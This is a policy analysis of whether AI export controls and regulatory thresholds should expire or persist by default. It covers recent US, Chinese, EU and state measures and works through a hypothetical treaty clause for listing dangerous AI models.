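BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the only entry on its list written for AI model weights. It had already restricted two models without relying on a published threshold. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and took both models offline to comply.

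The company said the directive did not specify the national security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 30 June the Commerce Department had reviewed the matter and lifted the restrictions, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

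The control on frontier models ended after 18 days because officials decided to lift it. This was the fastest removal among the AI controls considered here, but a poor guide to how quickly officials would lift a general listing. One large company had lost its newest products and had strong reason to press for a quick review, and officials had only two models to examine. A small exporter caught by an old threshold has much less leverage. The missing explanation would matter under either default, because nobody outside the government can judge whether a control is still warranted without knowing its purpose.

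Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily. AP describes nothing that would prevent a release if officials have not finished by then, so the default favours the developer.

### China's open-ended interim duty

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries announced a registration duty for technology exports (商务部, 2026). They plan to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 40. The duty covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to a foreign party, and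 it applies to deals already under way.

The announcement sets no end date for registration, which lasts until the ministries finish the catalogue. Comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries have no deadline for finishing, and the announcement has no provision for what happens if they abandon the catalogue. An American 0Y521 listing also controls an item while officials work on a permanent entry, but it expires if they take too long. The Chinese duty is lighter than a 0Y521 listing, though, because it requires companies to report a deal but does not itself require a licence.

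The draft catalogue would go further. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the core technology of a large model would need permission if the model met any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The ranking condition is unusual because it adjusts without official action, as a model drops out of the top ten when better ones appear. The ministries would still need to settle which ranking counts, and a competitor's launch could change whether a developer's model is controlled. But the other two conditions undo much of the benefit. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters would remain controlled for its size even if it fell to fiftieth place.

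The article names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers DeepSeek's model and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Foreign customers can still use Chinese models through apps and online services, which the draft does not treat as exports of technology.

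AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have their own fixed thresholds. An agent falls under the control if it can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide up the work with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of the subtasks. The control also covers a system that can run at least 60 agents at once, within limits on how much time they take and how often they disagree, or one that can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools nine times in ten. These thresholds describe what an agent can do more directly than a count of training operations does, but they will go out of date as soon as ordinary commercial agents meet them.

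China's commerce ministry has promised to promptly remove technologies that are no longer advanced from its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Its spokesperson made the promise in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster, and said that revisions since 2001 have removed entries as well as added them. The promise has no date, so it is looser than a review clause. "No longer advanced" is also a strange test for some of the entries. One proposed ban covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and a version that experts consider dated could still do a great deal of damage. The test makes more sense for the solar technologies, where the worry is presumably commercial.

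### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category. These duties have applied since August 2025 and have no sunset date.

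The threshold is easier to change than the duties. The act instructs the European Commission to amend it when necessary, for instance because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission adopts the change itself. The change then takes effect unless a majority in the European Parliament, or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

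The act grants that power for five years from 1 August 2024, then extends it automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end. This is the reverse of an ordinary sunset date, which ends a power unless somebody renews it. If an objection succeeded, the 10²⁵ threshold would remain in force and only new legislation could change it. Developers would still be subject to the control, but the quickest means of correcting it would be gone.

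The act's review clauses also require the Commission to report on the whole regulation by August 2029 and every four years after that, but a developer's obligations stay the same if a report is late. Four years is much too long a cycle for the threshold because training becomes more efficient so quickly. The threshold's accuracy therefore depends on whether the Commission uses its power to change it between reviews.

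California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. The existing definitions stay in force unless the legislature adopts a recommendation to change them.

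New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's first recommendations are due. Its final version uses thresholds similar to California's, requires incident reports within 72 hours and has no sunset date.

Reporting duties looked like good candidates for default expiry in the earlier illustrative figures, because officials can easily restore them after a lapse. Neither state chose default expiry, which is defensible if the duties are cheap to comply with. The earlier example set L at 2.5 and C at 10. If keeping an outdated reporting duty costs companies only 1 unit, the ratio of L to C rises from 0.25 to 2.5, and persistence is better even if officials never renew an unwarranted control. Writing a safety plan and reporting incidents probably is cheap for a developer with half a billion dollars in revenue. It would be less affordable for much smaller companies if training became efficient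 enough for them to cross 10²⁶, but the revenue test keeps the heaviest duties away from them.

### Relief that expires

In September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to businesses they own by half or more. The rule is meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Within six weeks BIS suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

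BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) lengthened the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS filed the notice four days before the suspension was due to end and published it on the last day. The notice gives no reason for the extension and does not assess how much listed companies had bought through subsidiaries during the suspension. BIS also wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would do so in later rulemaking.

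China's matching concessions followed the same pattern. Beijing extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US companies and organisations by two months from 10 November, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). China had also suspended a near-total ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, the first two of which are used in making some chips. That suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, and China extended it to 27 January 2027 (王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

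If a deadline passes without action, these measures take effect, whereas at Wassenaar and in the chemical security programme the controls lapse. If officials in Washington do nothing, for example, the restrictions on affiliates take effect. A government that wants to use a control in bargaining but fears losing it through neglect can therefore keep the control indefinite and put the sunset date on the concession. Each side's threat also remains credible because carrying it out requires no new decision.

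The uncertainty burdens companies. An American supplier whose customer is a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can ship in December 2026 but does not know whether it will need a licence in February. The suspension once had a year to run and now has two months. Terms shrank in the same way before the US law on sharing cyber threats ran into trouble. The decisions to extend seem to have followed the trade talks, and neither government has published evidence that the risk of diversion changed between November 2025 and November 2026.

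The American notice has two small faults that drafters can avoid. It extends the suspension "through" 10 January in its summary but "until" 10 January in its operative sentence, which leaves some doubt about whether the suspension covers that day. 10 January is also a Sunday, when the Federal Register is not published, so BIS would have to publish another extension by Friday the 8th to avoid a gap.

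### Federal bills with end dates

Members of Congress have put sunset dates on very different kinds of AI proposals. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a five-year compromise, but Blackburn then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

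Under that bill, the states would have regained their powers automatically in 2035, though Congress might have extended the bar before then. In 1998 it imposed a three-year bar on state taxes on internet access, which it extended several times and made permanent in 2016. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, objected to the length of the AI provision in a June 2025 newspaper article. He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so nobody could foresee what a ten-year bar would prevent. That argument applies equally to a ten-year control.

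Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it for up to ten years in total. The waiver would expire by default, so a company that failed to get a renewal would have to follow the original regulation again.

Supporters of strict rules sometimes accept a sunset date too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the same month, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight. If the programme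 lapsed, the government would lose this means of examining new models. Renewal would need the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. The chemical security programme lapsed despite broad support, which suggests that such support would not guarantee renewal.

### Pauses, bans and moving limits

Proposals to halt AI development differ even more in how they would end.

| Proposal | Stated end | If nobody acts |
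|---|---|---|
| Open letter calling for a pause, 2023 | None; "at least 6 months" | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | The aim covers only the 20 years |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The ban stays |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | When development can proceed without catastrophic risk | The ban stays |
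| Altman and Brockman's limits, 2026 | Each limit gives way once developers show adequate safeguards | The limit stays |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. People often remember that minimum as the full length of the pause. The letter listed work to do during the pause, such as developing shared safety protocols, but did not make finishing it a condition for resuming. No major laboratory paused, so what would have happened after six months is unknown.

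With a fixed period, a government can tell when it has kept its promise, but the end date isn't tied to the danger. In *A Narrow Path*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed preventing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years, to leave time to build institutions and a science of controlling it. If the science took 25 years, the period would end too early, and if it took eight, the world would go without the benefits for 12 years longer than necessary.

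The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised in October 2025, makes the end depend on conditions instead. It calls for a prohibition that stays in place at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The statement is a few lines long and does not name a body to judge either condition. If a treaty required its members to decide by consensus whether the conditions were met, one government could keep the ban in place by disputing the science, as one permanent member of the UN Security Council kept the embargo on Iraq. Some of the statement's signers would probably welcome so high a barrier, but governments that expect to lose from it would be less likely to join the treaty.

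The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a fuller proposal, an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The ban would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The agreement would also need a way to lower these numerical limits as training became more efficient, and requiring every member's consent would make that slow.

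On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that the limits change over time. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The current limit would therefore persist by default, and the burden of acting would fall on the laboratories that want to go further, which have the money and the motive to do so.

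Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a property of the finished model, so a developer could not use better training methods to keep an equally good predictor below the threshold, as it could if the threshold were a count of training operations. But like the operation count, perplexity misses much of what a model gains from tools or from later training on particular tasks. An agreement among laboratories would also need someone other than the laboratory concerned to decide whether its safeguards were adequate.

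### Outdated rules or a badly timed lapse

Chip companies make the main commercial argument against controls that outlive their purpose. SIA (2024), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, told BIS that overseas markets account for 75% of US chip sales, and that companies need this revenue to pay for research and new factories. On this view, keeping a control too long reduces sales abroad and therefore research at home, which helps foreign suppliers catch up until buyers can get the restricted product elsewhere.

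The mechanism is plausible, and the loss of satellite orders to European manufacturers is at least partly an example of it. But the 75% figure does not measure the damage, because it covers all foreign sales, most of which need no licence. The argument also supports narrowing a control or raising its threshold as much as ending it. Industry and allied governments protested mainly against the Diffusion Rule's worldwide scope, and a sunset date several years away would hardly have satisfied them.

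People who fear a lapse also point to how quickly AI changes, but they conclude that controls should not expire by default. Supporters of a conditional ban, such as the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, do not think anyone can predict when models will become dangerous. A sunset date chosen today might fall just after a jump in capability, when the control matters most and legislators have not had time to understand the change.

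The model of the two mistakes can represent this worry. In the earlier example, a six-month gap in a chip control gave an L of 5 against a C of 10, so expiry was the better default. If the harm instead starts at 10 units a year and doubles every year as models improve, a sunset date one year away gives an L of 10 and a ratio of L to C of 1. A date five years away gives an L of 160 and a ratio of 16. Both ratios are above the break-even of 0.67, so persistence is the better default, by a wide margin at five years.

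But the value of AI to honest customers is growing too. If the harm from keeping an unwarranted control also doubles every year, the ratio stays at 0.5 and expiry remains better. Much of the disagreement is about which of the two grows faster, and the fact that progress is fast doesn't settle that. People who expect models to help cause pandemics and cyberattacks before they transform the economy will want controls to persist, while those who expect large commercial gains and manageable risks will want them to expire.

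If a jump in AI capability comes from training that needs less compute, the dangerous models may already fall below the control's compute threshold, so preventing a lapse may not help. The best argument for keeping the control anyway is that an agency can amend an outdated control, whereas a lapsed one may be slow to return, as the chemical security programme has been.

People's views on expiry also depend on which measure would expire. Technology companies that complain about permanent controls have lobbied for long bans on state regulation, and opponents of those bans who worry about safety rules lapsing were glad to see the bans rejected altogether. A useful test of an argument for either default is whether the person making it would accept it for a measure they dislike. Hawley and Blumenthal pass that test in one respect, since their bill gives their own strict programme an end date.

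Experience with AI measures so far provides little evidence on whether controls should expire by default. The geospatial imagery software control is the only AI listing the United States is known to have renewed repeatedly, and it lapsed after the United States failed to win agreement abroad. The suspensions between Washington and Beijing have each come up for renewal at least once, and officials extended them for trade reasons. California's technology department is due to make its first recommendations in January 2027, and the European Commission's power over its threshold does not come up for extension until 2029.

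## Drafting the clause: one AI capability listing worked through

Suppose that 30 governments have signed an agreement on dangerous AI models. They meet each June as a Conference. An independent Institute tests models for them, and a Secretariat publishes the list of controlled models. One test scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. The governments want developers to get a licence before sending the weights of a high-scoring model abroad. The agreement, its bodies and its numbers are imaginary, but most of the mechanisms in the clause come from existing treaties and statutes.

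1. Each party shall require a licence for sending the weights of a listed model to another country. This duty has no end date.
2. The list covers every model that scores 60 or more on the laboratory test, except models on the exempt list and models that score no higher than one the public can already download.
3. The test and the score expire on 31 December 2029. Until then, the Institute may change the score once a year unless 16 parties object within 60 days. Each exemption expires after two years, and the Conference may extend it once.
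4. The Institute shall publish its evidence by 1 March of the year in which the test and score expire. The Conference votes in June and, if the motion falls short, again in October.
5. With 20 votes or more, the test and score continue for three years. With 16 to 19, developers must instead give 60 days' notice of each transfer, for two years, and the Conference may restore the licence duty at any time with 20 votes. With 15 or fewer, the listing ends.
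6. If the Conference cannot vote before the sunset date, the listing continues for six months, once per term. Those months count towards the next term.
7. The Conference may renew the listing three times. After that, the notice duty applies for two years.
8. The Secretariat shall delete expired text on the day it expires.

### What stays and what expires

If the score lapses, the duty no longer applies to anything, but the national laws and licensing offices remain, and one vote can bring the control back. The duty itself does not expire because rebuilding it would be slow, as 30 governments would have to ratify it again. Paying for the Institute should be a permanent obligation for the same reason.

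The test and the score expire because both become outdated. Test questions leak into training data, and testers get better at drawing out what a model can do. Once people connect it to better tools, a model that scores 55 may become as dangerous as one that scored 60 two years earlier.

When an exemption expires, the control gets stricter. This is how exemptions work under the Minamata Convention, a treaty that phases out products containing mercury. According to the text published by the United Nations, the ban on a product has no end date, but a country could register an exemption that expired five years after the phase-out date. The treaty's conference can extend an exemption once, for up to five more years, if the country reports why it still needs it.

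The Minamata Convention's public register lists 13 countries whose product exemptions ran to 2025. Only Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for more time. The conference granted all three requests in November 2025, according to its *Decision MC-6/7* (2025), and the other exemptions ended that December. India's first exemption covered every listed product, while its extension covers four groups, including thermometers and antiseptics. The conference may not have examined the requests closely, since only two of the three countries had supplied the additional information mentioned in the decision. Requiring countries to request extensions seems to have ended more exemptions than reviewing the requests did.

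The AI clause also adapts the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models that are no better than one the public can download. This exemption applies without a vote, so a single leak could release every closed model of the same ability from the licence duty. The Institute should run its own tests on the public model, since a competitor might exaggerate that model's score to free its own closed model from the control.

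### The evidence and the calendar

The first term is two years and later terms are three, because the governments know least about the model when they first list it. The evidence has to arrive early enough for governments to read it but late enough to be current.

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, has one of the most detailed calendars for such decisions. Its *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* requires a country that wants to extend an exemption to submit its case at least 12 months before the meeting that will decide it. The secretariat circulates the case a month later, collects other information until six months before the meeting, and issues its own report at least three months before. Countries have used the process only once, when South Korea asked to extend exemptions for two groups of chemicals, according to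 the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*.

On that calendar, the case for renewing the AI listing would be due in June 2028, five months after the control began. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* sets a much shorter lead time. Countries should preferably apply six months before the meeting and must apply at least two months before. The AI clause sets a lead time of a little over three months, and the Institute's test results should be no more than six months old.

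Someone also has to start the review. The EU's anti-dumping tariffs, like the American ones, expire after five years unless a review supports keeping them. *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires officials to publish a warning during the final year, such as the European Commission's *Notice of the impending expiry of certain anti-dumping measures* (2026). European producers then have until three months before the tariffs expire to request a review. For the AI listing, the Secretariat names a government in its warning to make this request instead.

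| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | A government proposes the listing, and developers start registering transfers |
| 1 January 2028 | The licence duty begins, with a score of 60 |
| 2 January 2029 | The Secretariat warns that the test and score will expire, and names the government that must respond |
| 1 March 2029 | The Institute publishes its evidence |
| June 2029 | The Conference votes on the first renewal |
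| October 2029 | The Conference votes again in writing, if the June motion fell short |
| 31 December 2029 | First sunset date |
| June 2032 | Vote on the second renewal, after the same steps |
| 31 December 2032 | Second sunset date |
| June 2035 | Vote on the third and last renewal |
| 1 January 2036 | The third renewal begins, and runs to 31 December 2038 |

The October vote is worth having because it makes a warranted listing less likely to lapse. If each vote on such a listing has a 90% chance of success, the listing has a 73% chance of surviving three renewals with one vote per term, and a 97% chance with two independent votes per term. The real gain would be smaller, because governments that object in June will often still object in October.

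### If the vote falls short

If fewer than 16 governments vote for the control, it ends, because most governments do not want it. With 16 to 19 votes, most still want it but fall short of two-thirds, so the notice duty takes over.

The notice duty only gives the developer's own government 60 days to stop a transfer under national law, if it has a suitable power. In the earlier example of a control on weights, expiry was the better default only if more than 98% of warranted renewals succeeded. If governments used the notice period to stop four in five harmful transfers, the required rate would fall to 90%. Governments without such a power would stop none, so the fallback would do little more than record transfers.

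The fallback must begin automatically to avoid a gap. During a health emergency, the World Health Organization can issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed. It can also issue standing recommendations for longer-term management, such as continued surveillance and reporting. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) explains that these require advice from a separate expert committee. WHO's last temporary recommendations on COVID-19 expired on 4 August 2023, and the standing ones followed on 9 August. The gap for mpox was about ten days. Neither kind of recommendation is binding, so the gaps probably did little harm, but five days without a control on model weights would be long enough to copy a model to another continent.

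American drug law shows how to avoid this. When a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug sooner than officials can finish the usual procedure, they can issue a temporary order. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, that order expires on the day the resulting permanent controls take effect.

### If the Conference cannot meet

The bridge applies when a pandemic or a war has kept the governments from deciding. It doesn't apply when they have voted and the motion has failed, since any losing side could otherwise claim another six months. Six months is enough to reach the next regular meeting in June.

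The European Union, like the United States, keeps an import tariff in force while officials review it, but the EU tariff expires if they have not finished within 15 months of starting. The time limit puts more pressure on officials to finish, but a warranted tariff could end because they were slow.

Supporters who expect to lose a vote could deny the Conference a quorum by staying away. They would gain six months, which is a reason to keep the bridge short. Those months count towards the next term, so repeated bridges could not extend the listing beyond its last possible date.

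### The cap and the dead text

The cap is in the agreement itself, so governments would have to ratify an amendment to lift it, which is harder than winning one more renewal vote. The Minamata Convention similarly bars countries from having an exemption more than ten years after a product's phase-out date. The Stockholm Convention has an exemption for articles that contain two flame retardants. Its members review the need for this exemption at every second meeting, but it must end by 2030, according to the Dutch government gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen.

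Those two caps limit exemptions, so the full ban applies once they are reached. A cap on a control is riskier because reaching it weakens the control, so the AI listing falls back to notice instead of ending outright. Two-thirds of the governments could also adopt a new listing with the same content. In that case, the cap would have made them argue the whole case again but would not have ended the control.

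Deleting expired text is the easiest step. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 0Y521 table and the Minamata register both still show expired entries. The European tariff rules require officials to publish a notice when a tariff expires. The Secretariat could likewise publish a notice when a listing expires, and keep a separate page with each listing's name, dates and votes.

### Three possible futures

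First, suppose the danger proves real. In March 2029 the Institute reports that novices helped by a high-scoring model complete far more of the dangerous steps than novices with a search engine. The Conference renews the listing with 24 votes. In 2031 the Institute lowers the score to 55 because new tools have made weaker models more useful to an attacker. The Conference renews the listing again in 2032 and 2035, and the governments then have until the end of 2038 to agree on a permanent version. If they miss that deadline, the cap weakens a control that is still warranted.

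Alternatively, the danger proves small, but the evidence in 2029 is inconclusive, and 21 governments vote to renew the listing out of caution. By 2032 the Institute has found that novices still fail at the practical steps, no matter how good the advice they receive. Only 14 governments vote to renew, so the listing ends on 31 December 2032.

In a third future, the danger is real but the Conference is deadlocked. Eleven governments refuse to renew in 2029 unless the others sell them more chips. The motion gets 19 votes in June and again in October, and on 1 January 2030 the notice duty replaces the licence duty. In June 2030 the governments settle the chip dispute and restore the licence duty with 22 votes. For the roughly six months in between, only the developer's own government can stop a dangerous transfer, and it has to act within 60 days.

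Three simpler clauses would have given different results under the same two-thirds rule. Pure expiry has the same terms but allows only one vote on each renewal and has no fallback. Pure persistence keeps the listing until 20 governments vote to remove it. Under the third clause, the listing expires in 2029 unless the Conference renews it, and once renewed it persists.

| Clause | The danger proves real | The danger proves small | The Conference is deadlocked |
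|---|---|---|---|
| Worked clause | The licence duty continues to 2038 | The listing ends in 2032 | The notice duty applies until the Conference restores the licence duty |
| Pure expiry | The licence duty continues if every vote succeeds | The listing ends in 2032 | The listing ends in 2029, with nothing in its place |
| Pure persistence | The licence duty continues | The licence duty continues | The licence duty continues |
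| Expiry until one renewal, then persistence | The licence duty continues | The licence duty continues | The listing ends in 2029, with nothing in its place |

Pure expiry fails if the Conference deadlocks, because the control lapses unless it is renewed. Pure persistence fails if the danger proves small, because only 16 governments want to drop the control in 2032 and removal needs 20. The clause that makes a listing persist after one renewal also fails in that case, because the Conference renewed the listing in 2029, before it had good evidence. The clause would have worked if the reassuring evidence had come three years earlier. It also fails if the Conference deadlocks in 2029, but not if it deadlocks in 2032, when the listing no longer needs renewal.

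Pure persistence also does better than the worked clause in the deadlock, because the licence duty never stops. A drafter who thinks a deadlock is likely and a leak of weights would be catastrophic could let 16 votes renew the listing, in which case the 19 votes in 2029 would have been enough. But up to 14 governments could then be bound by a control they had voted against, and they might enforce it badly.

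### Firms that wait or move early

Since the proposal becomes public in July 2027, a developer has six months to send copies of its weights abroad before the licence duty begins. BIS avoids this problem by making 0Y521 listings effective on the day it publishes them, but 30 governments could hardly negotiate a listing in secret. Some national controls also require advance notice. The U.S. Code requires officials to announce a temporary drug ban at least 30 days before they order it.

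The European tariff rules offer a model for such a period. When officials review a new exporter, they suspend the tariff but register its imports. If they find that the exporter was selling at unfairly low prices, they can collect the tariff back to the start of the review. Developers could likewise be required to register transfers of weights from the day of the proposal, and foreign recipients would have to meet the licence's security conditions once the duty began. This would work only for recipients in countries that have joined the agreement.

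If both votes have failed, a developer that finishes a model in November 2029 could wait until January and send the weights without a licence. The notice duty would still cover the transfer if the motion had won at least 16 votes. If it had won fewer, most governments would have decided against the control, so by their judgement the wait would do no harm.

### Bargaining over other matters

Whoever can block a renewal can ask for something in return. The US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement (USMCA) shows both this problem and a partial remedy. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* explains that the agreement ends after 16 years unless all three governments extend it, and that their first joint review comes in the sixth year, ten years before that end date. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews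 but Does Not Alter Current Trade Benefits*, the US trade representative said that talks would continue on the agreement and on trade deficits with each neighbour.

White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that, despite the refusal, the agreement stays fully in force until 1 July 2036, with a joint review every year, and that the three governments can extend it at any time. Ten years of warning removes the pressure of an imminent deadline, and the annual reviews let the United States repeat its demands. Ten years would be far too long for an AI test, but the AI clause follows the USMCA in allowing the control to be restored at any time.

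A blocking group can demand only as much as the others would lose from a lapse, and the notice duty reduces that loss. The Conference can also vote on each listing separately, although no rule will stop ministers from privately linking that vote to other issues.

### National laws on a different date

The United States kept its own limit on encryption software for 18 months after Wassenaar dropped the international one. A country could make the opposite mistake by copying the date of 31 December 2029 into its own law. If the Conference then renews the listing, the national control will still lapse unless the legislature acts too.

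The best solution is for each national law to cover whatever models are on the Conference's list on the day of the transfer. The U.S. Code does something similar for certain drugs that a UN treaty requires countries to control. If the United States contests the UN's decision, officials must still issue a limited domestic order in the meantime. If the UN reverses its decision and the treaty no longer requires the control, the order expires without repeal when the United States receives notice.

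Some constitutions don't allow a legislature to adopt an outside list in advance. A country with such a constitution could set its own sunset date three months after the international one, and provide for the control to end earlier if the Secretariat reports that the listing has ended. The three months would give its legislature time to copy a renewal into national law.

### Licences that outlive the listing

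American export licences now generally last four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A four-year licence issued in December 2029 would run until December 2033, almost four years past the first sunset date. The developer could still send the weights under the old terms even if the Institute had since lowered the score or found a new danger. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order back a shipment in transit, but a file of weights arrives within hours, which leaves little time to recall it. An AI licence should therefore cover a single transfer and last no more than six months.

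Under the American rules, the conditions attached to a licence stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the item no longer needs a licence, although the government can still punish earlier violations. That is sensible for most goods, but a foreign company that had promised to keep model weights in a secure data centre would be free to copy them as soon as the listing lapsed. The AI clause should therefore keep security conditions in force during the notice period and end them only when the listing ends outright.

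The clause should also name the exact moment when conditions end. For one group of pre-approved foreign buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *SNAP-R FAQs* set this as the day BIS publishes the rule removing the licence requirement. If a listing expires on its sunset date instead, there may be no such rule.

### A checklist for someone else's clause

1. What will the law require on the day after the sunset date if nobody has acted?
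2. Which parts will go out of date first, and can officials change them without reopening the whole control?
3. How many members can end the control by refusing to renew it, and how many can keep it by refusing to remove it?
4. Who has to publish evidence before the vote, and how old may that evidence be?
5. Is there time for a second vote before the sunset date?
6. If the body cannot meet, how long does the control continue, and could members cause the delay themselves?
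7. Is the cap on renewals harder to change than it is to win one more renewal?
8. Will each country's own control end, or continue, on the same day as the international one?
9. What happens to licences already issued, and to the promises that foreign recipients made to get them?
10. Who deletes the expired text, and by what date?
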